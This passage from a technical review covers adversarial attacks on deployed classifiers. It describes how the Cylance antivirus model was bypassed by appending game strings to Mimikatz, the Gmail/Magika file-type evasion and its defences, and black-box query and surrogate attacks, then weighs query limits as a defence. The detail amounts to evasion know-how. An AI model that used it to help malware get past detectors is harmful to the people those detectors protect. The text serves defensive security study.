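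The REOM experiments compare attacks that use a model's real weights with attacks that use a surrogate. Attacks using surrogates succeeded 10.23% of the time, while those using the rebuilt models and their exact gradients succeeded 89.03% of the time, with changes a hundred times smaller. Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude that earlier work had vastly underestimated the danger to compiled models. It is believable that the real weights help an attacker, but how much they help depends on the surrogate used for comparison. Cao and colleagues reached 66.6% on their apps with a surrogate, so 10.23% looks low for an attacker without the weights, and hiding them may not reduce the success rate that far.

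All four studies measure whether a model errs on an input the researchers prepared. They provide little evidence on whether an attacker could get that input into another person's phone. Most of this research also concerns image classifiers, which is another reason to look at antivirus software separately.

### Cylance

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to bypass Cylance, an antivirus product whose detector was a neural network. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the work in detail. Home users could buy a version of Cylance, so the researchers easily got a copy.

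They first turned on detailed logging, which showed a score for each file from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (harmless). They then reverse-engineered the program and found the encrypted model in one of its component files. The encryption method and key were easy to work out from the code, but at first they did not need them. They wrote a small program that loaded the product's own components, pointed it at the encrypted model, and called the scoring function directly. This let them score files privately as often as they liked and run the scoring step by step to see how it worked.

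The detector reduced each file to 7,000 numerical features and passed them through three layers of calculation to get a score. Many features depended on which strings of text appeared in the file. A separate mechanism overrode the score for a few dozen families of programs, presumably because the main model kept getting them wrong. One of these was an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the model to accept the game and that the model had become biased towards the game's text.

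The researchers bought the game Rocket League, extracted the text from its main program, and appended it to Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. Cylance's score for the file went from −852 to 999. They then decrypted the model and kept only the strings it used, which cut the added text from about 5 MB to 60 KB. When they appended this text several times, Cylance accepted 88.54% of 384 malicious test files. The malware still ran normally because programs ignore text added to the end of their files.

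The researchers learned which features were easy to change by reading the model, and they used the private scoring function to confirm that their guess about the game was right. They computed no gradients, and the $\epsilon$ limit was irrelevant because they could add as much text as they wanted.

Cylance disputed the phrase "universal bypass", SC Media reported at the time, and its own tests put the success rate at 50%. That figure comes from *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The notice adds that an attacker would have little work to do at either rate.

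Cylance issued a patch within three days of publication. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". In September, Skylight Cyber said the original trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight Cyber that it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight Cyber could not check this.

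Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies can do without robust training. They make an exception when anybody can buy the detector and take it apart, because they see few other workable defences in that case.

### One known component in a hidden pipeline

Cylance's attackers had the whole product, but more often a vendor ships or publishes one part and keeps the rest on its servers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) describes an attack on one such system, Gmail's malware scanning, with Google's permission.

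Gmail first compares an attachment with known malware signatures. It then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. One component that identifies file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file. Google had published Magika with its weights, and Gmail used the same version at the time. The researchers confirmed this by sending test files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with that of their own copy. The scanners were secret, so the attack aimed to get the malware sent to the wrong one.

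PGD doesn't suit this task, because changing most of the bytes in a file breaks it. The researchers looked for bytes that were safe to change, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. In most common formats, they could make room for over 1,000 of them near the start of the file. At each step, the attack used the gradient to find the bytes with the most influence on Magika's answer, then tried replacement values for those bytes and kept the one that worked best.

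Changing at most 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the type of at least 90% of files in each of seven common formats. With no limit on the number of bytes changed, the attack always succeeded.

These rates apply to Magika alone. The paper demonstrates an attack on the full pipeline with only one malicious PDF. To get it through, the researchers removed its extension, because Gmail blocked files ending in ".exe" and seemed to send those ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner. They also chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs already failed to detect and altered it to fool conventional file-type tools. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled, and it still opened correctly on one version of Linux. Users of other systems might have had to restore the extension.

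With their own copy of Magika, the researchers could test attacks on that one stage privately and without limit. They had to learn about the other stages by watching how Gmail handled real messages, which a mail provider can notice and restrict. The attack was still worthwhile because fooling the file-type detector was much easier than fooling a good PDF scanner.

Google's engineers then worked with the researchers on a version of Magika for Gmail that would differ from the public one. Retraining the same design with different random numbers helped against attackers who used a single substitute. When they used it to work out a ten-byte change to a file, the altered file fooled the retrained model 35% of the time, compared with 90% when they had the exact weights. But when they trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate rose most of the way back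 to 90%. Secretly changing which bytes the model reads failed in the same way, since an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes could still fool it more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also tried robust training. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained against changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15 bytes. Once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, nearly every attack worked.

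The chosen defence scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the model, using one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally applies at least ten. Full encryption would make the input look random and leave the model nothing to learn from. One round preserves enough structure for learning, but an attacker without the key can't tell how changing the file will affect what the model receives. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time, and some of those successes may have been ordinary errors on heavily altered files. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it.

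The defence assumes that the key stays secret. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who obtains the deployed model, or who can submit a very large number of files to it, could still get past it. Replacing a stolen key would also mean retraining the model, which is harder than changing a password. The researchers aimed only to stop the file-type detector from being the weakest part of the system.

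### Different models on different devices

A vendor could adapt the Gmail defence to shipped models by training several versions of its detector and spreading them among its customers, so that the attacker's copy differs from most of the others. This targets the last step of the attack, the reuse of one input everywhere, but does not prevent recovery, rebuilding or optimisation.

If a vendor shipped 20 retrained versions in equal numbers and the Magika figures applied, an input built on one version would work 90% of the time on the 5% of machines running that version and 35% of the time on the rest. On average it would fool about 38% of machines, compared with 90% if they all ran the same version. An attacker who bought several copies and obtained different versions could optimise an input against them together and regain much of the lost success rate. Training more substitutes had a similar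 effect against Magika.

Giving each version its own scrambling key ought to work better, because the 512 substitutes in the Gmail experiment also had keys that differed from the target's. But the experiment didn't cover devices, where an attacker can read the key of every copy they own. The vendor would also have to train and test a separate model for each key, and do it again with every update. Varying the keys would reduce the damage, but attackers may still have a reason to continue if a file that gets past a third of machines is profitable.

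### Protecting the weights

Other defences are meant to keep the attacker from getting a usable model, and most were developed to prevent theft. About half of the defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed deal with stolen intellectual property. None deals directly with adversarial examples, although roughly a third of the attack papers do. A defence that stops a thief may not stop an attacker who wants to cause errors, because the thief wants a copy that works as well as the original, while the attacker only needs one similar enough for adversarial examples to transfer.

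The strongest of these protections rely on trusted hardware, a part of the processor that the phone's own operating system can't look into. Others only disguise the model, which engineers call obfuscation. Huang and colleagues collected the effects and costs that designers have reported, including these:

| Protection | Method | Reported effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renames and disguises parts of the network | Similarity to the original structure falls to 0.67 | About 1% slower; 20% more memory; app grows by 3 to 60 MB |
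| DynaMO | Alters the weights so that they are correct only when paired operations run | Share of weights extracted falls from 99% to 53% | 28% more memory |
| MMGuard | Ties the model to a key derived from the app | A copied model is useless without the key | Start-up takes 50% to 69% longer; worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| NNSplitter | Keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware | Accuracy of the exposed part falls to 10% | Needs trusted hardware |
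| TZ-LLM | Runs a whole language model in trusted hardware | Shields weights from a compromised operating system | First output 5% to 28% later; the rest 1% to 5% slower |

Encryption alone blocks little beyond static analysis. An attacker can still run the app and capture the model as it loads, or find the key in the code, as Skylight Cyber did. These attacks take skill, and Huang and colleagues point out that unusual encryption and custom software make extraction unreliable in practice. This may help explain the failures in the study of 200,000 apps.

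Obfuscation makes the recovered file harder to understand and rebuild. However, a disguised model has to give the same answers as the original, so the correct calculation must run at some point on a machine the attacker controls. Zhou and colleagues, who built ModelObfuscator, later found that an attacker could defeat it by watching the app run. They designed DynaMO in response, but an attacker could still extract about half the weights. MMGuard has a related weakness, because the check for the right key runs on the attacker's phone, where they can study and rewrite it.

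These methods mostly delay attackers, and the delay may be getting shorter. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, writes that language models helped his security consultancy analyse five commercial endpoint protection products in days instead of weeks. One product category he describes ships with hundreds of detection rules that are readable after a single round of decryption. The post offers no data that an outsider could check, and a consultancy has an interest in the conclusion. Still, his account fits with what is known about how these products work, since any detection made on a customer's machine has to rely on something stored there.

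Trusted hardware can prevent an attacker from recovering a model if the whole model runs inside it. This is difficult because the protected area of a phone often has little memory and limited access to the chips that speed up neural networks. Many designs therefore protect only the most sensitive part of the model and leave the rest exposed. TSQP, from 2025, is designed for models whose weights are stored as small integers. It leaves the integers exposed but hides the scaling factors needed to convert them back to weight values. Another design, TEESlice, keeps a public model outside the protected area and the private additions inside. This is a sensible defense against theft, but it lets an attacker see which public model the private one came from, and *Smart App Attack* needed little more than that information.

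Partial protection has led to a sequence of attacks and repairs. Some designs disguise the weights and send them to the ordinary graphics processor for the heavy calculation. Wang and colleagues found that they could recover the private weights of a fine-tuned language model by matching the directions of its disguised weights with those of its public parent. They called the attack ArrowMatch and proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which randomises the directions but increases running time by about 46%. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reported an attack that breaks ArrowCloak by exploiting low-rank structure, a regularity that makes it possible to describe a large table of numbers with far fewer numbers.

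Running everything inside trusted hardware avoids this contest, and the figures for TZ-LLM suggest that the delay is tolerable even for a language model. But phones differ in their processors, model formats and software, and Huang and colleagues find no widely adopted system that lets ordinary developers use trusted hardware across all of them. Signals such as power use and timing can also reveal a model's architecture, though these attacks have performed poorly outside the laboratory. Even if the weights are perfectly sealed, the attacker can still test files on the device.

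## How unlimited queries become an attack

Even if trusted hardware stops a malware author from reading the weights in their copy of a detector, they can still submit a file, read the result, change the file and submit it again. One result reveals very little, but several thousand can substitute for the gradient and let the attacker produce a file that gets past every copy of the product.

### Sealed devices and free queries

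Suya, Suri and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. Their most concrete example of unlimited queries is a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave (trusted hardware such as Intel's SGX). The attacker pays nothing per query, and the vendor has no log of the queries if the device is offline. Skylight Cyber's researchers started with this kind of query access to Cylance's model, before they decrypted it.

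Sealing the weights can still slow an attacker down, because a sealed model has to run on the chip it shipped with, though an attacker can buy several devices. Someone who extracts the model can move it to faster hardware. The experiments in *STROKE* (2026), which attacks classifiers by drawing strokes on images, ran on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip that can evaluate altered versions of many images at once.

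An attacker who has the device can therefore usually query it as many times as they like, unless the device limits attempts, as Face ID does, or the product must contact the vendor before returning a result.

### What black-box attackers have to work with

Suya and colleagues classify black-box attackers along four dimensions. This table lists the levels from least to most helpful for the attacker, with examples for the malware detector.

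| Dimension | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive access | None; some | An author who can only email a file to the victim has none; one who owns a copy of the detector has plenty |
| Feedback | The label only; scores for the top few labels; scores for every label | A pop-up warning gives a label; Cylance's detailed log gave a score |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap with the target's training data; partial; complete | A public malware collection that the vendor also used gives partial overlap |
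| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model; enough | A handful of samples; a large archive |

They also note separately whether the attacker can download a model already trained on similar data, since this can make up for having no data.

Published attacks cover these combinations unevenly. Commercial services often return scores for only the top few labels, yet just one of the 164 attacks was designed for that case. None was designed for an attacker with plenty of data from a different source than the target's, although anyone can collect such data from the internet. Attacks may therefore have low success rates in these settings only because few researchers have worked on them.

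### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the attacker sees the full scores $f(x)$. They can then calculate the loss themselves, and $\ell(x)$ will stand for $L(f(x), y)$. To find how the loss depends on one value of the input, they raise that value slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the results:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x + h e_i) - \ell(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

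Here $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is a small number. If raising a pixel value by 0.01 gives a loss of 2.003 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 1.997, the slope is 0.006 divided by 0.02, or 0.3. This method is called finite differences, and the ZOO attack brought it to neural networks in 2017. Once the attacker has a slope for every value, they can take a PGD step as if they had read the weights.

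A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and each needs two queries, so one gradient requires 301,056 queries. An attack of 100 steps takes about 30 million queries.

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost by changing all the values at once in random directions, a technique known as natural evolution strategies, or NES. The attacker draws $n$ random vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

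$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(x+\sigma u_j) - \ell(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the test changes. Each bracket measures how much the loss rises along one random direction. Directions that raise the loss a lot get a large positive weight, and directions that lower it get a negative weight, which reverses them. The weighted average points towards the gradient, and it gets more accurate as $n$ grows. With 50 pairs, each step costs 100 queries and 100 steps cost 10,000.

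| Method | Queries per gradient | Queries for 100 steps | On a local copy, at 100 a second | On a metered service, at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided finite differences | 301,056 | 30,105,600 | About 3.5 days | About 82 years |
| 50 pairs of random directions | 100 | 10,000 | 100 seconds | 10 days |

An attacker with a local copy can use either method. On the metered service, finite differences are impractical, but an attack using random directions takes only ten days.

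The two rows don't give equally accurate gradients, however. Fifty random directions cover a tiny part of a 150,528-dimensional space, so the estimate is very noisy. A small step along it raises the loss only about 2% as much as a step of the same length along the exact gradient. If the gradient stayed the same for all 100 steps, much of the noise would cancel, and the combined direction would be about 18% as effective. Poor directions can be good enough because, as *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes, natural images tend to lie close to the point where a classifier changes its answer. Robust training is meant to move that point further away, which should make noisy estimates less useful.

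Attackers can also search fewer dimensions. Suppose they choose changes on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 blocks, with three colour values per block, and enlarge the result to full size. The search then has 2,352 dimensions instead of 150,528, and even finite differences need only 4,704 queries per gradient. The attacker gives up fine detail, but many of the more efficient attacks that Suya and colleagues reviewed rely on a similar reduction.

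### Following the boundary when only the label is returned

Finite differences fail if the detector returns only a label. A tiny change to the input nearly always leaves the label the same, so nearly every difference is zero. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where the model's label changes.

The Boundary Attack (2018) starts from an input that the model already labels in the way the attacker wants. To get a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", the attacker starts with a photograph of a dog and gradually changes it until it looks like the cat but the model still labels it "dog". Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the cat photograph about the same, with a small move towards that photograph. The attacker submits the result to the model and keeps it only if the label is still "dog". If too many results fail this test, the attacker makes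 smaller moves.

The Boundary Attack discards the information in its failed proposals. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) uses both successes and failures to estimate the boundary's orientation. Let $\varphi(x)$ be $+1$ if the model gives the label the attacker wants and $-1$ otherwise. Each round has three stages.

1. The attacker takes an input that already fools the model and searches along the line between it and the original. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains the boundary, and ten such tests narrow the location to about a thousandth of the line. Call the point just on the attacker's side $x_t$.
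2. They submit $B$ slightly altered copies of $x_t$, each moved a distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u_b$, and compute
$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$
Copies with the wanted label pull the average towards them, and the others push it away, so $\hat v$ points roughly straight across the boundary.
3. They take a longer step along $\hat v$, shortening it if the model stops giving the wanted label. The next round starts from this new point.

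In the third stage, the attacker moves away from the boundary to leave room for the next search, which usually meets the boundary at a point nearer to the original. If each round uses 100 queries for directions and 20 for searching, 50 rounds use 6,000 queries. Sending them takes a minute at 100 queries a second and six days at 1,000 a day.

Later attacks use fewer queries for the searches. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the original. If only one gives a wrong label, the boundary is closer in that direction, and the attacker doesn't need its exact location. *DeltaBound Attack* (2022) works within a limit of 1,000 queries. With fewer queries, the change is usually more visible, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey whose examples took between 300 and 10,000 queries.

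Hiding the scores makes attacks harder. For attackers who wanted a particular wrong label, Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost every time. They also tested a service that returns only the top label and its score. They adapted a full-score attack to this setting, and it did much better than the only existing attack designed for it. But at most query budgets, a label-only attack called SignFlip did better still. The score gives attackers extra information, so stronger attacks on such services probably remain to be found. The difference between top-score and full-score access hardly matters for a malware detector, because it has two labels whose scores add up to one, so the top score determines the other.

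An attacker with a sealed device may also choose a different method from an attacker using a metered service. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. BayesOpt uses a statistical model of earlier results to pick each query, and it succeeded more often at low query counts. RayS chooses its queries with much less computation, and it succeeded far more often in the same running time. An attacker with unlimited queries would choose RayS, so comparing attacks only by query count can lead a tester to pick the wrong one for a shipped product.

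Boundary attacks don't carry over directly to malware, because a blend of a game and a password stealer won't run, while a blend of two photographs is still an image. An attacker could instead search over edits that keep the program working. For example, the Cylance bypass began with about 5 MB of added game text. An attacker who saw only labels could delete that text one portion at a time, keeping each deletion that left the file undetected.

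### Random search

Random search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. The attacker proposes a change $\delta_t$, submits the changed input once, and keeps the change if the loss goes up:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \delta_t & \text{if } \ell(x_t+\delta_t) > \ell(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This works on models that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees. The hard part is proposing changes that are likely to help. In 2019 *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* reported that the most efficient attacks still typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands of queries. Its method, SimBA, takes fewer than 20 lines of code. It adds or subtracts a fixed amount along one randomly chosen direction at a time, and it reached a similar success rate with far fewer queries.

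Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, changes a whole patch with each query. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes in which each colour value is $\epsilon$ above or below the original. It then picks a square at a random position and gives every pixel in it the same new combination of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ for red, green and blue. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. On the 224 by 224 image, a square 50 pixels wide covers 7,500 of the 150,528 values. Most image classifiers combine neighbouring pixels early in their calculations, so changing a solid patch tends to have more effect than changing the same number of scattered pixels.

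The attacker barely has to search on easy images. When Suya and colleagues ran Square Attack on Inception-v3, the starting pattern fooled the model on about 35% of images, before the attacker had used any feedback. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255, a fairly generous limit.

Square Attack still needs fewer queries on average on ImageNet than RIBA, a newer attack introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026). But on the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 2,779 queries and RIBA needed significantly fewer. RIBA also had a lower median query count against a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier on which Square Attack's opening stripes seem to work less well. Even 2,779 queries take only 28 seconds on the local copy in our example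 and under three days on the metered service.

### Training a surrogate on the answers

An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate for a transfer attack. They submit inputs to the target, record the outputs, and train their own model to reproduce them. They can then run PGD on the surrogate as often as they like. Papernot and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2016, and Cao and colleagues' attack on phone apps worked similarly.

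*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examines 47 papers on copying image classifiers this way. Some assume the attacker has images like those the target was trained on, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Others use related, unrelated or artificial images. Query budgets range from under 10,000 to over a million.

There are several ways to measure how good the copy is. Accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, whether or not the target is right. For someone planning a transfer attack, the important measure is transferability. Let $F(x)$ be the label the target returns, and let $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$ be adversarial examples that fool the surrogate, made from inputs with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Transferability is the share that also fool the target:

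$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x'_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Larger perturbations transfer more easily, so a value of $T$ means little without the perturbation limit. Oliynyk and colleagues found twelve papers that reported transferability, but the largest limit among them was 90 times the smallest, so the papers' figures can't show which method builds the best surrogate.

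Copying a model can take many queries. Suya and colleagues give the example of DisGUIDE, which uses no real images and needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Those queries would take about 11 hours at 100 a second on a local copy of the classifier, and about 11 years at 1,000 a day. However, the attacker only has to copy the model once, and can then design any number of adversarial examples without further queries. A less accurate copy that takes fewer queries may also be enough, because it only has to share the target's weaknesses.

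### When surrogates fail to transfer

An attacker who can't query the target has to guess how the vendor trained it. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) measured how much a wrong guess weakens the attack. They collected photographs from Bing and Google for three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). For each task they trained 24 models, varying the source of the photographs, the architecture and the balance between the two classes. They then used each model as a surrogate against the others, running about 13,000 tests.

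A difference in architecture reduced transfer most visibly. Attacks that worked well between models of the same design often had little effect on a model of a different design. This was true even of the attack that did best overall, which was designed to transfer and fooled nearly every target in some of the tests on photographs of men and women. Attacks also transferred better on that task, where the models made more mistakes, than on bicycles and motorbikes, which the models told apart almost perfectly.

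Simple edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, did surprisingly well against attacks that used gradients or scores. The edits did better in 24% of comparisons on the two easier tasks and 30% on the hardest, mostly when the surrogate had the wrong architecture. The researchers allowed quite visible changes, which probably favoured the simple edits.

Class balance also affected the results. When a model was trained on four times as many photographs of one class as of the other, disguising the rarer class as the common one was easy and the reverse was very hard. This could matter for security products. If a vendor trains its detector mostly on harmless files, an attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless has the easier task.

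An attacker without queries also doesn't know when to stop optimising. Suya and colleagues built adversarial examples on four surrogates at once and tested them on other models during the optimisation. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but kept getting better against the target long afterwards. The success rate of one attack that needed a particular wrong label rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. Against a target with robust training, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack still seemed to be improving, judging by the surrogates' losses.

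Even a few queries help with both problems. By testing candidates on the target, an attacker can find out which surrogate works and which version of the altered input to keep.

### Combining surrogates with queries

The simplest way to combine transfer and query attacks is to try a transfer attack first and run a query attack only if it fails. Suya and colleagues tested this by building adversarial examples on four surrogates and submitting them to the target, then running Square Attack on the images that hadn't transferred. The comparison used the same experimental set-up as ODS-RGF, an earlier attack that uses surrogates to suggest query directions.

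| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed about a twentieth of the queries that Square Attack used alone. On a service that allows 1,000 queries a day, the average attack would use about an eighth of one day's quota instead of more than two days' worth. The surrogates in this experiment were standard image classifiers trained on the same kind of data as the target. A malware author may not have a surrogate that similar to the vendor's detector, so the reduction in queries could be smaller.

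Newer attacks do more of the work before querying the target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several that first learn from surrogate models or image generators, then use queries to adjust to the target. One of them, DifAttack, trains on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that fool a model from those that make up the visible picture. During the attack, it changes only the features that fool the model, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search.

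The lowest counts come from *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), which trains an image generator in advance. On ImageNet, it reports that attacks aiming for a particular wrong label succeeded 93.71% of the time against the network DenseNet-169, with an average of 2.12 queries. Against DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, the success rate was 64.05% with an average of 60.26 queries. The researchers ran these comparisons themselves, and the counts leave out the computation for training the generator. An average near two means that most of the attacks on DenseNet-169 succeeded almost at once, so they depended much more on what the attacker had learned beforehand than on the target's feedback. A query quota based on Square Attack's 2,317 queries would be far too high to stop an attacker with good surrogates.

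### How many queries match full knowledge

These experiments show that certain numbers of queries are enough. A defender would also like to know whether some smaller number is too few for any method of attack. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) prove lower bounds of this kind in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. They treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of a range. With no queries, the attacker knows nothing specific about the trained model. As the number of queries grows without limit, the attacker learns exactly what the model computes.

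Their attacker tries to cause at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge could cause. The query complexity of a learning method is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can do this for at least 99% of possible training sets. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the particular training examples or any random numbers used in training. The theory covers two-label classifiers that return only the label, and it measures changes to an input with the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance.

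The main theorem rests on a counting argument. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^q$ possible records of what the attacker has seen. The attacker's method is fixed, so it can lead to at most $2^q$ different plans, where a plan specifies how to alter every input. Suppose any single plan works against at most a fraction $p$ of the models that training might have produced. Then $2^q$ plans can cover at most a fraction $2^q p$ of them. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ therefore needs

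$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

If no plan works against more than one in a million of the possible models, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. The bound is higher when training can produce many different boundaries that require different attacks. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as high entropy.

They illustrate this with data on two parallel lines, one for each label. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example, so its boundary is jagged and depends everywhere on where the training examples happened to fall. The number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A classifier that separates the same data with one straight line is much easier to attack, because two searches find two points on the line, and those points determine the rest of it however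 large the training set.

Another theorem connects query complexity to ordinary accuracy. Let $\delta$ now be the model's ordinary risk and $\eta$ its adversarial risk. Suppose also that no input within the attacker's reach has a probability above $C\delta$ of being misclassified by a newly trained model. Then

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

So a more accurate model can require more queries to attack, but the logarithm makes that number grow very slowly. In an artificial task that Głuch and Urbanke discuss, a network has an error rate of about $10^{-20}$, yet an attacker with full knowledge can make it fail half the time. Even with $C = 1$, the formula guarantees only that an attacker needs at least 64 queries.

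The condition on $C$ is also hard to meet in practice. It requires that retraining the model on fresh data rarely reproduces the same mistake, but transfer attacks succeed because separately trained models share mistakes. For example, files altered to fool Magika still fooled a retrained version 35% of the time. If a classifier in the theorem's setting behaved like that, $C\delta$ would be at least 0.35. The fraction in the formula would then be below 1 even for $\eta = 1$, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

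Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any classifier, at most doubling its ordinary risk. It guarantees a number of queries proportional to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon}$$

where $s$ is the distance separating the two classes, $d$ is the number of input values and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. For the 224 by 224 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. Ignoring the unknown constant, a guarantee of 1,000 queries would apply only to changes 388,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes. Almost any realistic attacker can make larger changes than that.

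The theory is even less help to a vendor of malware detectors, because it assumes that the attacker needs a plan that works on a large share of inputs. A malware author usually needs only one file that the detector accepts, and may find it long before learning a method that works on files in general. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that one could instead count the queries needed to attack a single chosen input.

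## Limits on queries and when a defender may rely on them

No theorem gives a useful query limit low enough to stop every attack, so a vendor has to compare any limit with the attacks that people have built. A vendor that runs the model on its own server also controls how much each answer reveals, who can open an account, how often the model changes and what happens to a customer who submits something malicious.

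### What each control changes

| Control | Quantity it changes | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and prices | Number of queries | Wait, pay, or open more accounts |
| Returning less output | Information per query | Use a method that needs only the label |
| Identity checks | Number of accounts | Buy or fake identities |
| Retraining | How long a successful input keeps working | Attack again, or look for inputs that fool several versions |
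| Banning after a flagged input | Cost of a failed query | Use a method that fails less often |

Charging for queries stops only the attacks that use the most of them. Commercial image classifiers typically charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). At that price, a finite-difference attack that needs 30 million queries would cost $30,000 to $45,000, but an attack that uses random directions and needs 10,000 queries would cost at most $15. A quota slows the attacker instead. At 500 queries a day, the random-direction attack takes 20 days. The vendor can't cut the quota much further without turning away customers who have many files to scan.

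Returning less output makes each query less useful. Suppose a small change to a file moves its score from 0.8512 to 0.8507. A service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.85 both times, so the attacker can't see that the score fell. Adding random noise has a similar effect, but if the noise is fresh each time, the attacker can average it away. Averaging 100 repeats cuts the noise to a tenth but takes 100 times as many queries. The attacker can also ignore scores and follow the decision boundary using only labels, which the service must return to be useful. In tests by Suya and colleagues for *SoK*, attackers did much worse with only labels when they needed a particular wrong label. A malware author has only one wrong label to aim for, so that result may overstate the protection.

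Identity checks make it harder for an attacker to get around a query quota by opening many accounts. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key, and argue that such a barrier works when getting past it is more trouble or risk than attacking the model. They also recommend checking whether customers behave as expected. Their example is a user of a translation service who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs, none including French. An anti-malware vendor might look for a small accounting firm that uploads 500 variants of one program every day.

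Retraining that changes the model enough limits how long an attack stays useful. Raff and colleagues describe quarterly retraining as a slow way to do this. They cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. But an attack that needs 2,317 queries, the average for Square Attack in the previous section, takes about five days at 500 queries a day, so the resulting file would work for the remaining 86 days of the quarter. To interrupt the search, the vendor would have to retrain every few days. Some mistakes would survive even frequent retraining, as the retrained version of Magika showed.

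### Detecting a search from its queries

Most query attacks, including HopSkipJump, submit long runs of nearly identical inputs. Stateful detection therefore stores recent queries and compares each new one with them. If a new query is too similar, the service rejects it or bans the account.

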